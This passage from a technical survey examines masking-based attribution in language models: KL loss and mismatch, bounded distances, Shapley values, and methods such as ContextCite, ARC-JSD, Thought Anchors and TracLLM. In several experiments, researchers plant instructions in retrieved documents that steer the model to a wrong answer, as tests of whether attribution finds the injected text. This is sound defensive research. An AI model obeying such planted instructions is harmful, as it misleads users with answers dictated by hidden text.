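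The formula applies to the average loss over tokens, and the loss for "France" alone may be much larger or smaller than that average. The formula also requires Q to be the same for every token. Value Zeroing and fixed routing break that condition, so the average loss can fall below the information, because some of that information remains in the attention weights.

Covert and colleagues derive the same link for explanation methods in general. If the loss compares predictions with the true label, it measures information about the label only when the model is optimal. If it compares the masked model's predictions with its own full predictions, as the KL loss does, the model need not be accurate. The loss then measures information about the model's output rather than about the truth, as a test of faithfulness should.

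### What a mismatch does to the scores

Suppose a prompt has a gap filled by either token A or token B, with equal probability. The model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 if the token is A and 0.1 if it is B. The average prediction is 0.5, and the token carries 0.368 nats of information about the answer. But when the token is masked, the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8.

| Masked model's probability of "yes" | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
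|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the average prediction | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 1.146 | 0.591 |

Mismatch accounts for 0.223 nats of the average loss of 0.591 nats. The larger problem is that it falls unevenly on the two tokens. The model depends on A and B equally, but the loss from masking B now appears about 31 times as large as the loss from masking A. An attribution that correctly gave A a high score would therefore do badly on prompts containing A.

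With a loss of 0.037, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that masking A changes the probability of "yes" by no more than 14 percentage points, and the actual change is 10. The inequality does not limit the effect of swapping A for B, which changes the probability by 80 points. A small masking loss means that the model's prediction is similar with the mask and with the token, which can happen even if the token is decisive. Li, Kang and colleagues overinterpret a loss near zero when they take it as a sign that the token has no influence on the outcome.

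Mismatch can also make an irrelevant token look important. If the model answered "yes" with probability 0.5 for both A and B, the token would carry no information. A masked prediction of 0.8 would still produce a loss of 0.223 nats, all of it mismatch. Testing more prompts wouldn't cancel the mismatch, because it is never negative.

A poor prediction from partial input makes removed tokens look more informative, but it makes kept tokens look less informative on average. *Learning to Explain* (Chen et al., 2018) trains a network to pick the features that carry the most information about a model's output. That information can't be computed directly, so the training maximises a lower bound on it. The bound reaches the true value only if the approximate prediction from the kept features matches the correct conditional prediction, so a poor approximation lowers the estimate.

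A decoder-only model isn't trained to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information, so it may not give the average prediction when one replaces a token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) contrasts such models with a diffusion language model, which learns to predict masked tokens at every position, so the mask appears throughout its training. This should bring its prediction closer to M, but doesn't guarantee that the two will be equal.

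### Averaging a token away

Shilpika and colleagues compute the average prediction from a language model's own probabilities. They put every token in the vocabulary into the gap, one at a time, and record the probability of the original response. They then average these probabilities, weighting each one by how well its token fits the words on both sides of the gap. This takes a lot of computation because it covers the whole vocabulary.

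A decoder-only model scores only how well a candidate fits the words before the gap, so the researchers use Bayes' rule to account for the words after it. For "Peru", they would multiply the probability of "Peru" after "The capital of" by the probability of "is" after "The capital of Peru". They do the same for every other candidate and rescale the results so that the weights add up to one. This takes one pass through the model per candidate, or about 50,000 passes for a single position in the prompt with GPT-2's vocabulary.

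Their attribution score is the log of the ratio between the response's probability with the full prompt and its average probability over the candidates. This is a target drop for the whole response, with M in place of Q. Using M in the KL loss would also remove the mismatch term, but the weights would reflect how plausible each phrase is under the model rather than how often it actually occurs.

Because the score has a sign, it can identify a token that makes the response less probable than its likely replacements would. In one case, the prompt to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct began with the label "Passage", gave a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked when the probe was launched. The response contained the right year but rambled. The token "age", the second half of "Passage", had a negative score, and the model's preferred replacement was "entence". When the researchers changed the label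 to "Sentence", the response became more coherent. A KL loss would have shown that the token mattered, but not whether it made the response more or less probable.

Covert and colleagues give another reason to prefer this kind of averaging. They prove that, for a given probability distribution over combinations of features, averaging over the plausible values of the missing features is the only way to remove them that obeys the laws of probability. A fixed replacement can also obey those laws, but only under a different distribution, in which the missing feature always has that value. For example, replacing "France" with an end-of-sequence token would be correct if every prompt had an end-of-sequence token in that position.

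Averaging over plausible replacements can make a token look informative even when the model ignores it. If a tester removes several tokens together, the remaining tokens influence which replacements are plausible, so an ignored token can still affect the average. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this drawback for anyone studying how the model calculates its predictions, and suggest that other removal methods may suit that purpose better.

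### Usable information

Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could, in theory, decrypt them, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing.

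Their alternative starts with a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use. Each predictor gives a distribution for the outcome Y, either after seeing the input X or after seeing nothing, written ∅. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average value of −log(probability of the actual outcome) that any predictor in the family can achieve with the input, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest that any can achieve without it. The usable information is

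I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the mutual information. For a smaller family, it can be much lower, and decrypting a message can raise it, even though processing can never raise mutual information. To apply to masking one token, the definition has to account for the rest of the prompt. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) includes a conditional version, which measures how much information one variable adds to what another already provides, for a given family of predictors.

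A masking test resembles this calculation, but it uses the same frozen model with and without the input, whereas usable information uses the best predictor for each case. In the example with A and B, if the outcome is the model's own answer, a predictor given the token has an average log loss of 0.325 nats. The best predictor given no input assigns 0.5 and has a log loss of 0.693, so the difference is 0.368, the true information. The frozen model assigns 0.8 when the token is masked and has a log loss of 0.916, so the difference is 0.591. The extra 0.223 is the mismatch term again, here the added loss from using a predictor that hasn't adapted to the missing token.

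Xu and colleagues rule out such a family with a condition called optional ignorance. If a predictor in the family can produce some distribution for one input, the family must also contain a predictor that produces it for every input and for no input at all. An observer can therefore always disregard the input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. A single frozen model doesn't meet this condition, so when the outcomes are true labels rather than the model's own outputs, the difference computed from that model can be negative on average.

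The value can be negative for a single case, even with a proper family of predictors. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of usable information, which compares the log-probability of one outcome with and without the input. This is like a target drop with a separate predictor fitted for each condition. A negative value means the prediction would have been better without the input.

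O'Connor and Andreas applied usable information to language models in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021). They shuffled or deleted words in the earlier part of a text and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They warn that a model that cannot use distant text at all may still predict worse when that text's structure changes, in which case the drop in performance would be due entirely to mismatch.

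## Other output measures and answers of many tokens

The KL loss is one of several ways to compare the output distributions P and Q. Some testers look only at the probability of one output, some count wrong answers, and some use distances with an upper limit. The choice of measure can change which token appears to matter most. For longer answers, testers must also choose whether to keep the answer's wording fixed or let the model write a new answer after masking.

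### One example, several measures

Suppose again that the full prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "Lyon" 0.05 and all other outputs 0.05. Masking three different tokens changes these invented probabilities in three ways:

| Effect of masking | Paris | Lyon | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" vanishes | 0.95 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| "Paris" weakens | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Lyon" overtakes "Paris" | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

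The common measures give these results:

| Measure | "Lyon" vanishes | "Paris" weakens | "Lyon" overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of "Paris" | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Target drop for "Paris" (nats) | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Top answer changes | no | no | yes |
| KL loss (nats) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.018 | 0.063 | 0.145 |

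The KL loss scores the token whose masking makes "Lyon" vanish about twice as high as the token whose masking weakens "Paris", and nearly the same as the token whose masking changes the answer. The Hellinger distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence also cover the whole distribution, but they score weakening "Paris" much higher than making "Lyon" vanish.

The first two rows differ only in scale. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 and a fall from 0.0003 to 0.0002 are the same target drop, but in plain probability the first fall is 3,000 times as large. Plain probability suits a tester who cares about what the model is likely to write. It is impractical for long answers, because even a good answer of 100 tokens has a tiny probability. Captum offers both measures and uses log-probability by default.

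Accuracy is the coarsest measure. The tester masks tokens in many prompts and counts how many more answers are wrong. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.90 to 0.51, accuracy doesn't change because "Paris" is still the top answer, but a further fall to 0.49 may count as a full error. Accuracy also requires correct labels and misses changes from one wrong answer to another. But it is easy to interpret for someone who sees only the model's top answer, which may be why Joshi and colleagues report it alongside confidence in their whitespace test.

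### Distances with an upper limit

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σᵥ (√P(v) − √Q(v))²).

The Hellinger distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no output in common. Huang and Chan compute it over the whole vocabulary. Their scores on BoolQ could still exceed 1 because they divide one Hellinger distance by another.

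The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares P and Q with the distribution halfway between them, A = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½D(P‖A) + ½D(Q‖A).

For every output v, A(v) is at least half of P(v) and at least half of Q(v), so the ratios P(v)/A(v) and Q(v)/A(v) are never more than 2. The JSD therefore can't exceed log 2, which is 0.693 nats or exactly 1 bit. Like the Hellinger distance, it gives the same value whichever distribution comes first.

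When masking changes every probability by only a small fraction, the KL loss is about four times the JSD, and the JSD is about equal to the squared Hellinger distance. All three then rank tokens in nearly the same order. They can differ much more when some output becomes far less probable. Suppose the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.001 after one masking and to one in a billion after another, with all other outputs grouped together. The KL loss is 5.9 nats for the first masking and 18.3 for the second, but the Hellinger distance only increases from 0.81 to 0.83. It is debatable whether that difference should count, since "Paris" has almost no probability left in either case.

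Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, argue for the JSD on the grounds that the KL divergence becomes huge or unstable when the masked run gives almost no probability to an output, and that a few such outputs can dominate a total. The "Lyon" example supports this objection. They also claim that there is no principled reason to choose one direction of the KL divergence over the other, but the purpose of an attribution is a reason to choose D(P‖Q).

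### Similar outputs

None of these measures uses the meaning of the outputs. If masking moves probability from "Paris" to "paris" in lower case, they treat the change exactly like a move to an equally probable wrong city. Optimal transport avoids this by asking how much it would cost to turn P into Q by moving probability between outputs:

W(P, Q) = min Σᵤ,ᵥ T(u, v) c(u, v).

Here c(u, v) is the cost of moving one unit of probability from output u to output v, and T(u, v) is the amount moved. The minimum is over all plans T that turn P into Q.

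Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.90, and "paris" and "Lyon" have 0.05 each. Suppose also that the distance between the two spellings is 0.1 and the distance from either spelling to "Lyon" is 1. Masking one token moves 0.50 of the probability from "Paris" to "paris", which gives a transport distance of 0.05. Masking another moves 0.10 from "Paris" to "Lyon", which gives a transport distance of 0.10. The second token therefore ranks higher by transport distance, while the first ranks far higher by KL loss, at 0.61 nats against 0.05.

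Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) present *GiLOT*, an attribution method that estimates how the absence of each input token changes the distribution over all the sequences the model might generate, taking the similarity of tokens into account. They report better results than existing methods on several faithfulness measures, using Llama models of various sizes.

The difficulty is choosing a distance between each pair of tokens. Spelling distance makes "Paris" and "Pairs" close, and embedding distance may make "Paris" and "Lyon" close because both are French cities, although only one is the capital. Li and colleagues make this objection in their JSD paper and add that a fixed table of distances ignores how a token's meaning depends on its context. The computation is also heavy, because one of their models has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and a full table would have some 23 billion entries.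 Keeping only the few hundred most probable tokens makes it manageable, but the number to keep is another arbitrary setting.

### The KL loss of a whole answer

A language model gives a probability to a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the answer so far. P and Q can therefore be distributions over complete answers y = (y₁, …, yₙ). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

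log(P(y)/Q(y)) = Σₜ log(Pₜ(yₜ)/Qₜ(yₜ)),

where Pₜ and Qₜ are the distributions for token t after the same earlier answer tokens. Averaging over answers drawn from P gives the chain rule:

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[D(Pₜ‖Qₜ)].

E is the average over the earlier answer tokens that the model would write with the full prompt. If the end of the answer counts as a token, the rule also covers answers of different lengths.

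There are too many possible answers to list, so testers usually score one. If the model samples the answer from P, its log-ratio log(P(y)/Q(y)) is an unbiased estimate of the KL loss, though it may be very noisy. Suppose the prompt is a question about the capital of France and the river that runs through it. With the full prompt, the model begins with "Paris" 99% of the time and "Rome" 1% of the time. With "France" masked, the figures are 20% and 80%. Suppose also that the probabilities for the river depend only on the city named, so masking doesn't change them. An answer that begins with "Paris" gives an estimate of 1.60 nats, and one that begins with "Rome" gives −4.38. The KL loss is the average of these estimates, weighted by the full-prompt probabilities, which is 1.54 nats.

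A tester with the full probabilities can get a better estimate by computing D(Pₜ‖Qₜ) over the whole vocabulary at each step of the sampled answer and adding up the results. This estimate is also unbiased, and it is never negative. In the example it gives 1.54 nats for both answers, because the probabilities change only at the first step, where they don't yet depend on the sampled answer.

Both estimates are biased if the answer isn't a random sample. When the user supplies no answer, Captum by default has the model generate up to 25 tokens, taking the most probable token each time. The result is the target drop for one typical answer, which is reasonable to explain but differs from the loss over all the answers the model might have given.

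### What a fixed answer hides

To score a fixed answer, the tester feeds its earlier tokens to the model along with the masked prompt. These tokens may contain the information that the tester removed. In the river example, suppose the model follows "Paris" with "Seine" and "Rome" with "Tiber" 98% of the time, and otherwise picks the other river. If the tester fixes "Paris" and then masks "France", the probability of "Seine" doesn't change, and "France" gets a score of zero for that token. But if the model writes its own answer to the masked prompt, the probability of "Seine" falls from 97% to 21%.

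The loss for the whole answer still includes the effect of "France", because that effect appears in the loss at "Paris". The problem arises when someone wants to explain only part of the answer. A heat map for "Seine" would highlight "Paris" in the answer and leave "France" blank. The map would describe the last step correctly but mislead a reader about why the model mentioned the Seine.

In *The Attribution Contract*, Nguyen (2026) traces this ambiguity to generated tokens being both outputs of the model and inputs to its later predictions. He considers it more than an implementation detail. An attribution for a long answer should therefore specify whether earlier answer tokens count as features to score, as fixed background, or as consequences of the prompt that may change when the prompt does.

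### Tracing an answer to retrieved text

Fixed answers are common in work on retrieval, where a system finds documents and a model answers a question from them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the sentences that led the model to make a statement. They distinguish these from the sentences that support the statement, since a model may misread its source. The method works as follows:

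1. Generate a response from the full set of documents.
2. Delete a random subset of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and compute the probability p of the original response. Repeat this 32 or more times.
3. Convert each probability to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and is easier to fit with a linear model.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences were present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

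The penalty suits the data because only a few sentences usually matter. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the documents contained 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions were enough to find the two that were mainly responsible. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute a sentence of a response using its probability given the documents, the question and the response so far. The score therefore leaves out any influence that passes through earlier sentences. If the first sentence of a response states a fact from the documents and the second draws a conclusion from it, the documents may appear to have little influence on the second.

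The ContextCite experiments cover question answering and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The main test deletes the one, three or five top-scored sentences and measures the target drop for the original statement. With 32 deletions to learn from, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite leads partly because it learns from the same kind of deletion and the same response probability that the test uses.

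A separate experiment avoids that circularity. The researchers changed the model's response by planting instructions in the documents, so they knew the cause. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

ARC-JSD, the method in the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, removes each sentence in turn and uses no linear model. It keeps the original response fixed, computes the JSD between the full and reduced contexts at each response token, and sums the values. It then attributes the response to the sentence whose removal gives the largest total. In MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, the contexts average 93.6 sentences, so ARC-JSD needs about 95 runs, while ContextCite uses a fixed number such as 32 or 256.

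On four models from the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, Li and colleagues report an average gain in accuracy of about 10.7% over earlier methods. On MuSiQue, the JSD also did better than the KL divergence and optimal transport. Accuracy here is how often the top-ranked sentence is the one the dataset marks as containing the answer. These labels show where the answer is, but the model may have found it elsewhere or known it already. The results are therefore good evidence that ARC-JSD finds supporting sentences, but weaker evidence that it faithfully identifies the ones the model used.

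One of the paper's medical examples shows the difference. Asked why patients shouldn't take ACE inhibitors (a type of blood-pressure drug) during pregnancy, the model cited the danger to the fetus, as the context did. It also listed high potassium and swelling as effects of taking the drug while pregnant, but the context listed them only as general side effects. The sentence about those side effects scored 16.71, close behind the 20.31 for the sentence about pregnancy. The model very probably took its claim about potassium and swelling from the side-effects sentence, even though that sentence doesn't support it.

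The JSD is limited to one bit for each token, so the total can grow by as much as one bit per token. No chain rule justifies the sum, since the JSD between two distributions over whole answers can't exceed one bit. The published scores also need some caution, because the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre." has a printed score of 41.86 but only 22 characters. Even with one token per character, the formula couldn't give more than about 22 bits.

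Scores for single tokens show that a fixed answer can hide some of the effect of masking. In a longer answer to the same question, about who founded a shipbuilding company, the tokens "Am", "Wil", "Ay" and "re" stood out. The rest of "Amos" and "Wilfrid" did not, probably because the model could complete the names from their first letters without the source sentence.

### Letting the model write a new answer

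The alternative is to remove something and let the model continue freely. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with the sentences that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences each.

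To score a sentence, they have the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. In the first set, the model writes its own replacement for the sentence, which may repeat the original in other words, so they keep only the continuations whose replacement has a different meaning. The score is the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers without the sentence and with it. They group continuations by final answer, so differences in wording don't affect the score.

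The score puts the distribution without the sentence first, the reverse of the order in the KL loss, so it emphasises answers that the sentence rules out.

They compared this with an older approach that interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once. By that measure, the sentences that carry out calculations matter most. When the model can instead continue freely, the most important sentences are those that make a plan or express doubt and backtrack. A plan has little effect on an immediate answer because the model hasn't yet done the work the plan calls for.

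In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning first leads toward 20, because it counts four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits without dropping the leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence, it switches to converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the correct answer, 19. Free continuation identifies that sentence as the turning point, but forced answers do not.

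In another test, Bogdan and colleagues kept the original solution fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured the KL divergence at each later token. This captures a sentence's direct effect on later text, while free continuation includes its effect through the sentences in between. Scores from the two tests had an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, given the noise and the difference in what the tests measure, but the agreement is still weak enough that one test is a poor substitute for the other.

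Free continuation takes a lot of compute, since scoring every sentence of an average solution would require more than 14,000 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. The estimates are also noisy. If two conditions have the same five possible answers with the same probabilities, comparing 100 samples from each still gives an average KL divergence of about 0.04 nats. An answer that appears 1% of the time will be missing from 37% of sets of 100 samples, and if it is missing only from the second distribution's set, the estimated divergence is infinite unless the tester adjusts the counts.

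### Incomplete probabilities and text alone

When an interface returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens, the lists for the full and masked prompts may differ. A token that has dropped off the masked prompt's list still provides information, because its probability can't exceed the smallest one listed. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 on the full prompt and is missing from a masked list that ends at 0.05. Grouping all other outputs together gives

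KL loss ≥ 0.90 log(0.90/0.05) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.95) = 2.38 nats.

There is no matching upper bound, since an unlisted token may have become almost impossible. The Hellinger distance has both. Let B be the sum of √(P(v)Q(v)) over the tokens on both lists, and let r and s be the probabilities that P and Q leave for everything else. Then

1 − B − √(rs) ≤ H² ≤ 1 − B.

If the lists show only "Paris" and "Lyon" in the case where "Paris" weakens, the distance must be between 0.26 and 0.41. The KL loss is at least 0.23 nats and has no upper limit.

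If an interface returns only text, the tester has to compare samples. *Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, the method in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), measures how sensitive the output is to each input token. It accounts for chance differences between runs of the same prompt and assumes nothing about the form of the model's distribution. Dehghani, Akram and colleagues (2025) change parts of the prompt and measure how much the generated text changes. One of their measures is Word Mover's Distance, a form of optimal transport between the words of two texts. This distance can be small for a paraphrase, but it may also be small between "19 bits" and "20 bits", which are different answers.

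Sampling repeatedly for every prompt takes many queries. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, move most of this work into training. They collect prompts and responses from the model under study and train a second network to score how well a response fits a prompt. A third network then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a chosen part of the response and leave the ones that don't. During training, they can also send reduced prompts to the original model and use its new responses to correct the scoring network. After training, attributions require no further queries to the original model.

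These scores measure how well sentences match, based on many training examples. Training can only partly tie the scores to what the model would have written without a given sentence. If a prompt contains a fact that the model already knows, the sentence stating it will match the response whether or not the model used it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational rather than causal. A tester could check them by deleting the selected sentences and sampling new responses, but this requires the queries that the method was meant to avoid.

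## Tokens that repeat or depend on each other

The loss from masking several tokens together rarely equals the sum of their separate losses. If the tokens repeat the same information, the sum is too small, because the model can still get that information from the others when only one is masked. The sum is too large when the tokens are useful only in combination, because masking any one of them removes the benefit of all of them, and the sum counts that same loss once for each token.

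Suppose a prompt contains two clues to a yes-or-no question. With both clues, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. With neither, it gives each answer 0.5, and the KL loss is

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give examples of the two ways in which clues can be related. In one, the question is when a TV series comes out. One passage states the date and another instructs the model to output it, so either passage suffices. In the other, the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, so the model needs both. With the invented probabilities above, the losses in nats are:

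| | Either clue suffices | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the first clue alone | 0 | 0.368 |
| Masking the second clue alone | 0 | 0.368 |
| Sum of the separate losses | 0 | 0.736 |
| Masking both clues | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The KL losses from masking each clue separately can also fail to add up to the joint loss when each clue has the same effect whether or not the other is present. Suppose each clue triples the odds of "yes". Together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, again a probability of 0.9. Masking one clue leaves odds of 3:1, a probability of 0.75, and gives a loss of 0.072 nats. The two separate losses add up to 0.145 nats, far below the loss of 0.368 from masking both, although neither clue repeats the other. The effects add up exactly on the log-odds scale, which ContextCite uses for its linear fit. A joint KL loss above the sum of the separate losses is therefore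 weak evidence of repetition unless the separate losses are close to zero.

### Sharing the loss with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to masking, it averages the extra loss from removing a token over all the orders in which a tester could remove the tokens. If N is the set of all n tokens and L(S) is the loss from removing the set S, the Shapley value of token i is

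φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [L(S ∪ {i}) − L(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of tokens that doesn't contain i. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Two clues can be removed in only two orders. If either clue suffices, the full loss of 0.368 comes from the second removal, and if the model needs both, it comes from the first. Each clue is removed first in one order and second in the other, so its average loss is 0.184 in both cases. These averages add up to the joint loss, which the losses from single removals don't do in either case, and clues that play equal roles get equal values. But the averages don't show whether either clue suffices or the model needs both. To show that, a tester should report the loss from removing a clue first and the loss from removing it last, rather than only their average.

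Calculating exact Shapley values requires the loss for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n units. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, states that this limits the exact method to small numbers of documents. With more units, testers usually sample M random orders. For each order, they remove the units one by one and record how much the loss increases at each removal. They then average each unit's increases over the M orders. This takes about Mn runs.

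Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, prove a limit on the sampling error. If the measure lies between 0 and B, then with probability 1 − δ every estimate is within

B √(2 log(2n/δ)/M)

of its true value. They use M = 50 for about ten sentences. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed error is then 0.49, about half the scale, and getting it down to 0.05 would take nearly 4,800 orders. This is a worst case and actual errors are usually smaller, but the guarantee says little at the settings people use. Chen and colleagues can afford many orders because they don't run a language model on each subset. A small trained network estimates the value of a set of sentences instead, so the scores describe that network's estimates and only indirectly the language model.

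*TokenShapley* (2025) also replaces the language model with something simpler, a nearest-neighbour search. Exact token-level values take little compute for this search, so the method doesn't need sampling. *llmSHAP* (2025) addresses a different source of error. When a model samples its answers at random, the same subset can get a different value each time. Storing the first result for each subset preserves the formal properties of Shapley values and reduces the number of runs, while averaging several samples per subset makes the scores more stable.

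### How a faithful attribution can fail the test

Suppose a prompt states a fact twice and an attribution correctly gives both statements high scores. Masking either one alone changes nothing, so a test that correlates scores with the effect of masking one statement at a time counts both scores as mistakes. An attribution that gave both statements zero would do perfectly on this test. Chen and colleagues report that leave-one-out gave duplicated sentences scores near zero. Testing occlusion by masking is circular, which is particularly harmful here because the method and the test both miss the importance of the same tokens.

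A duplicate should score zero if the attribution is meant to show whether the prompt could do without that sentence, but not if it is meant to show where the model got something in its output. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach with a method called RISE. It scores each part of a prompt by its mutual information with the output, given all the other parts, so that repeating an instruction doesn't make it look more important.

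Sengupta and colleagues illustrate their aim with directions to a café. Two people tell a walker to turn left, a third says to turn right, and the walker turns left. The aim is for an explanation to credit the first speaker and give almost nothing to the second, who merely repeats the advice. But Sengupta and colleagues also prove that their definition gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, so the first speaker gets no credit either. They also claim that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original text unchanged, which can't be true if adding a copy reduces the original's score to zero.

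Apart from the mismatch term, the average single-token KL loss measures conditional information, so RISE has the same limitation as masking one unit at a time. In a GPT-2 experiment with overlapping passages, the two methods had identical averages on both measures that Sengupta and colleagues report.

Their work also shows the opposite problem. In one example, removing the question from a prompt had such a large effect that the question got 0.92 of the total score, one passage got 0.08 and the other three parts got nothing. They regard this as a failure because the model needs a question regardless of the evidence. A light version of RISE gives the question a score of about zero. A tester interested only in the evidence could more simply keep the question fixed and mask the passages. But if the attribution is meant to cover the whole prompt, a score of zero for the question is hard to defend.

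Averaging over plausible replacements doesn't solve the problem of repetition. If the rest of the prompt implies a token, most of the plausible replacements are that same token, and the average prediction hardly differs from the original. Shilpika and colleagues observed this pattern on seven prompts and eight models. They measured how uncertain each model was about a hidden token given the rest of the prompt. Tokens with scores near zero mostly had low uncertainty, except in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest models. This uncertainty separates two reasons for a near-zero score. A token the model could easily guess may matter but repeat something else in the prompt, while a token it couldn't guess made no difference to the response.

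When a test removes tokens cumulatively, the order of removal determines which token appears to cause the loss. If an attribution ranks one copy of a fact first and the other sixth, the first five removals may have no effect and the sixth may cause the entire 0.368-nat loss. An attribution that ranks the copies first and second gets credit for that loss after two removals, even though it differs only in where it ranks the second copy. When the model needs two clues together, removing one causes the whole loss. The test then can't check where the attribution ranked the other clue, because removing it has no further effect.

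A single token can be necessary for a current model to answer correctly. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), deleting a single token from causal reasoning problems sometimes reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy by 100 percentage points. If a prompt contained two such tokens, their separate losses would add up to 200 points, even though accuracy can fall by at most 100.

### An experiment with planted copies

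Retrieval systems often return repetitive text because they choose documents that resemble the same query. Wang and colleagues tested how well attribution methods handle this repetition by planting the text that caused the output. In one experiment, they inserted at five random places in long documents an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, then split the text into 100-word passages. In another, they added five misleading texts to a database, and the system retrieved 50 texts from it per question. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each method had to find the planted texts.

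The table shows results for one dataset of each kind. Precision is the share of selected passages that were planted or contained planted text, and times are per answer.

| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | Planted documents (NQ) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
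| Linear fit to random removals | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |
| Keep one passage at a time | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |

Removing one passage at a time did badly because the other copies still produced the wrong answer. Shapley sampling did much better, but Wang and colleagues used only five orders for the planted instructions and ten for the planted documents, to keep the computing time close to TracLLM's. If any one of five copies is enough, the copy removed last in each order gets credit for the whole loss. After five orders, a given copy still has a 33% chance of having no credit.

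TracLLM needs fewer runs because it masks passages in groups. To find K passages, it splits the text into somewhat more than K groups, scores them, keeps the best K, halves those and repeats until each group is a single passage. For 200 passages and K = 5, this takes about 60 runs per order instead of 200. TracLLM also averages only the largest fifth or so of a group's effects, on the grounds that the small ones come from orders in which a partner was missing. In the two-clue example, keeping only the larger effect would give each clue a score of 0.368 in both cases. The clues would stand out better against irrelevant text, but their scores would add up to twice the joint loss and still wouldn't show how the clues are related.

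The method in the last row of the table gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the wrong answer. It was as precise as TracLLM on MuSiQue and took about a hundredth of the time. It works because each planted text is enough to produce the wrong answer by itself. It would fail on the example of Alice's and Charlie's heights, where neither statement alone supports the answer. The experiment is strong evidence against single removals when text repeats, but it hardly tests how well TracLLM and the other methods find clues that the model needs together. *AttnTrace* (2025) criticizes TracLLM's running time, which is still hundreds of seconds for a single response.

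### Masking pairs, spans and random subsets

To find out how two tokens are related, a tester can mask them separately and together and compute

L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B).

This is 0.368 if either clue suffices and −0.368 if the model needs both, so it distinguishes the two cases, which have the same Shapley values. A prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, so masking every pair and every single token, plus running the full prompt, takes 5,051 runs. Masking every group of three would add 161,700 runs. Masking pairs is not enough if a fact appears three times, because masking any two statements leaves the third.

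Masking spans of neighbouring tokens takes fewer model runs than masking every possible pair. A 100-token prompt has only 99 neighbouring pairs, and these include many phrases whose words work together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the model's judgement from positive to negative, and methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores without showing that they form a double negative. Masking the span "never fails" and comparing the effect with that of masking each word alone would reveal the connection. Masking spans doesn't help with facts that appear in different paragraphs.

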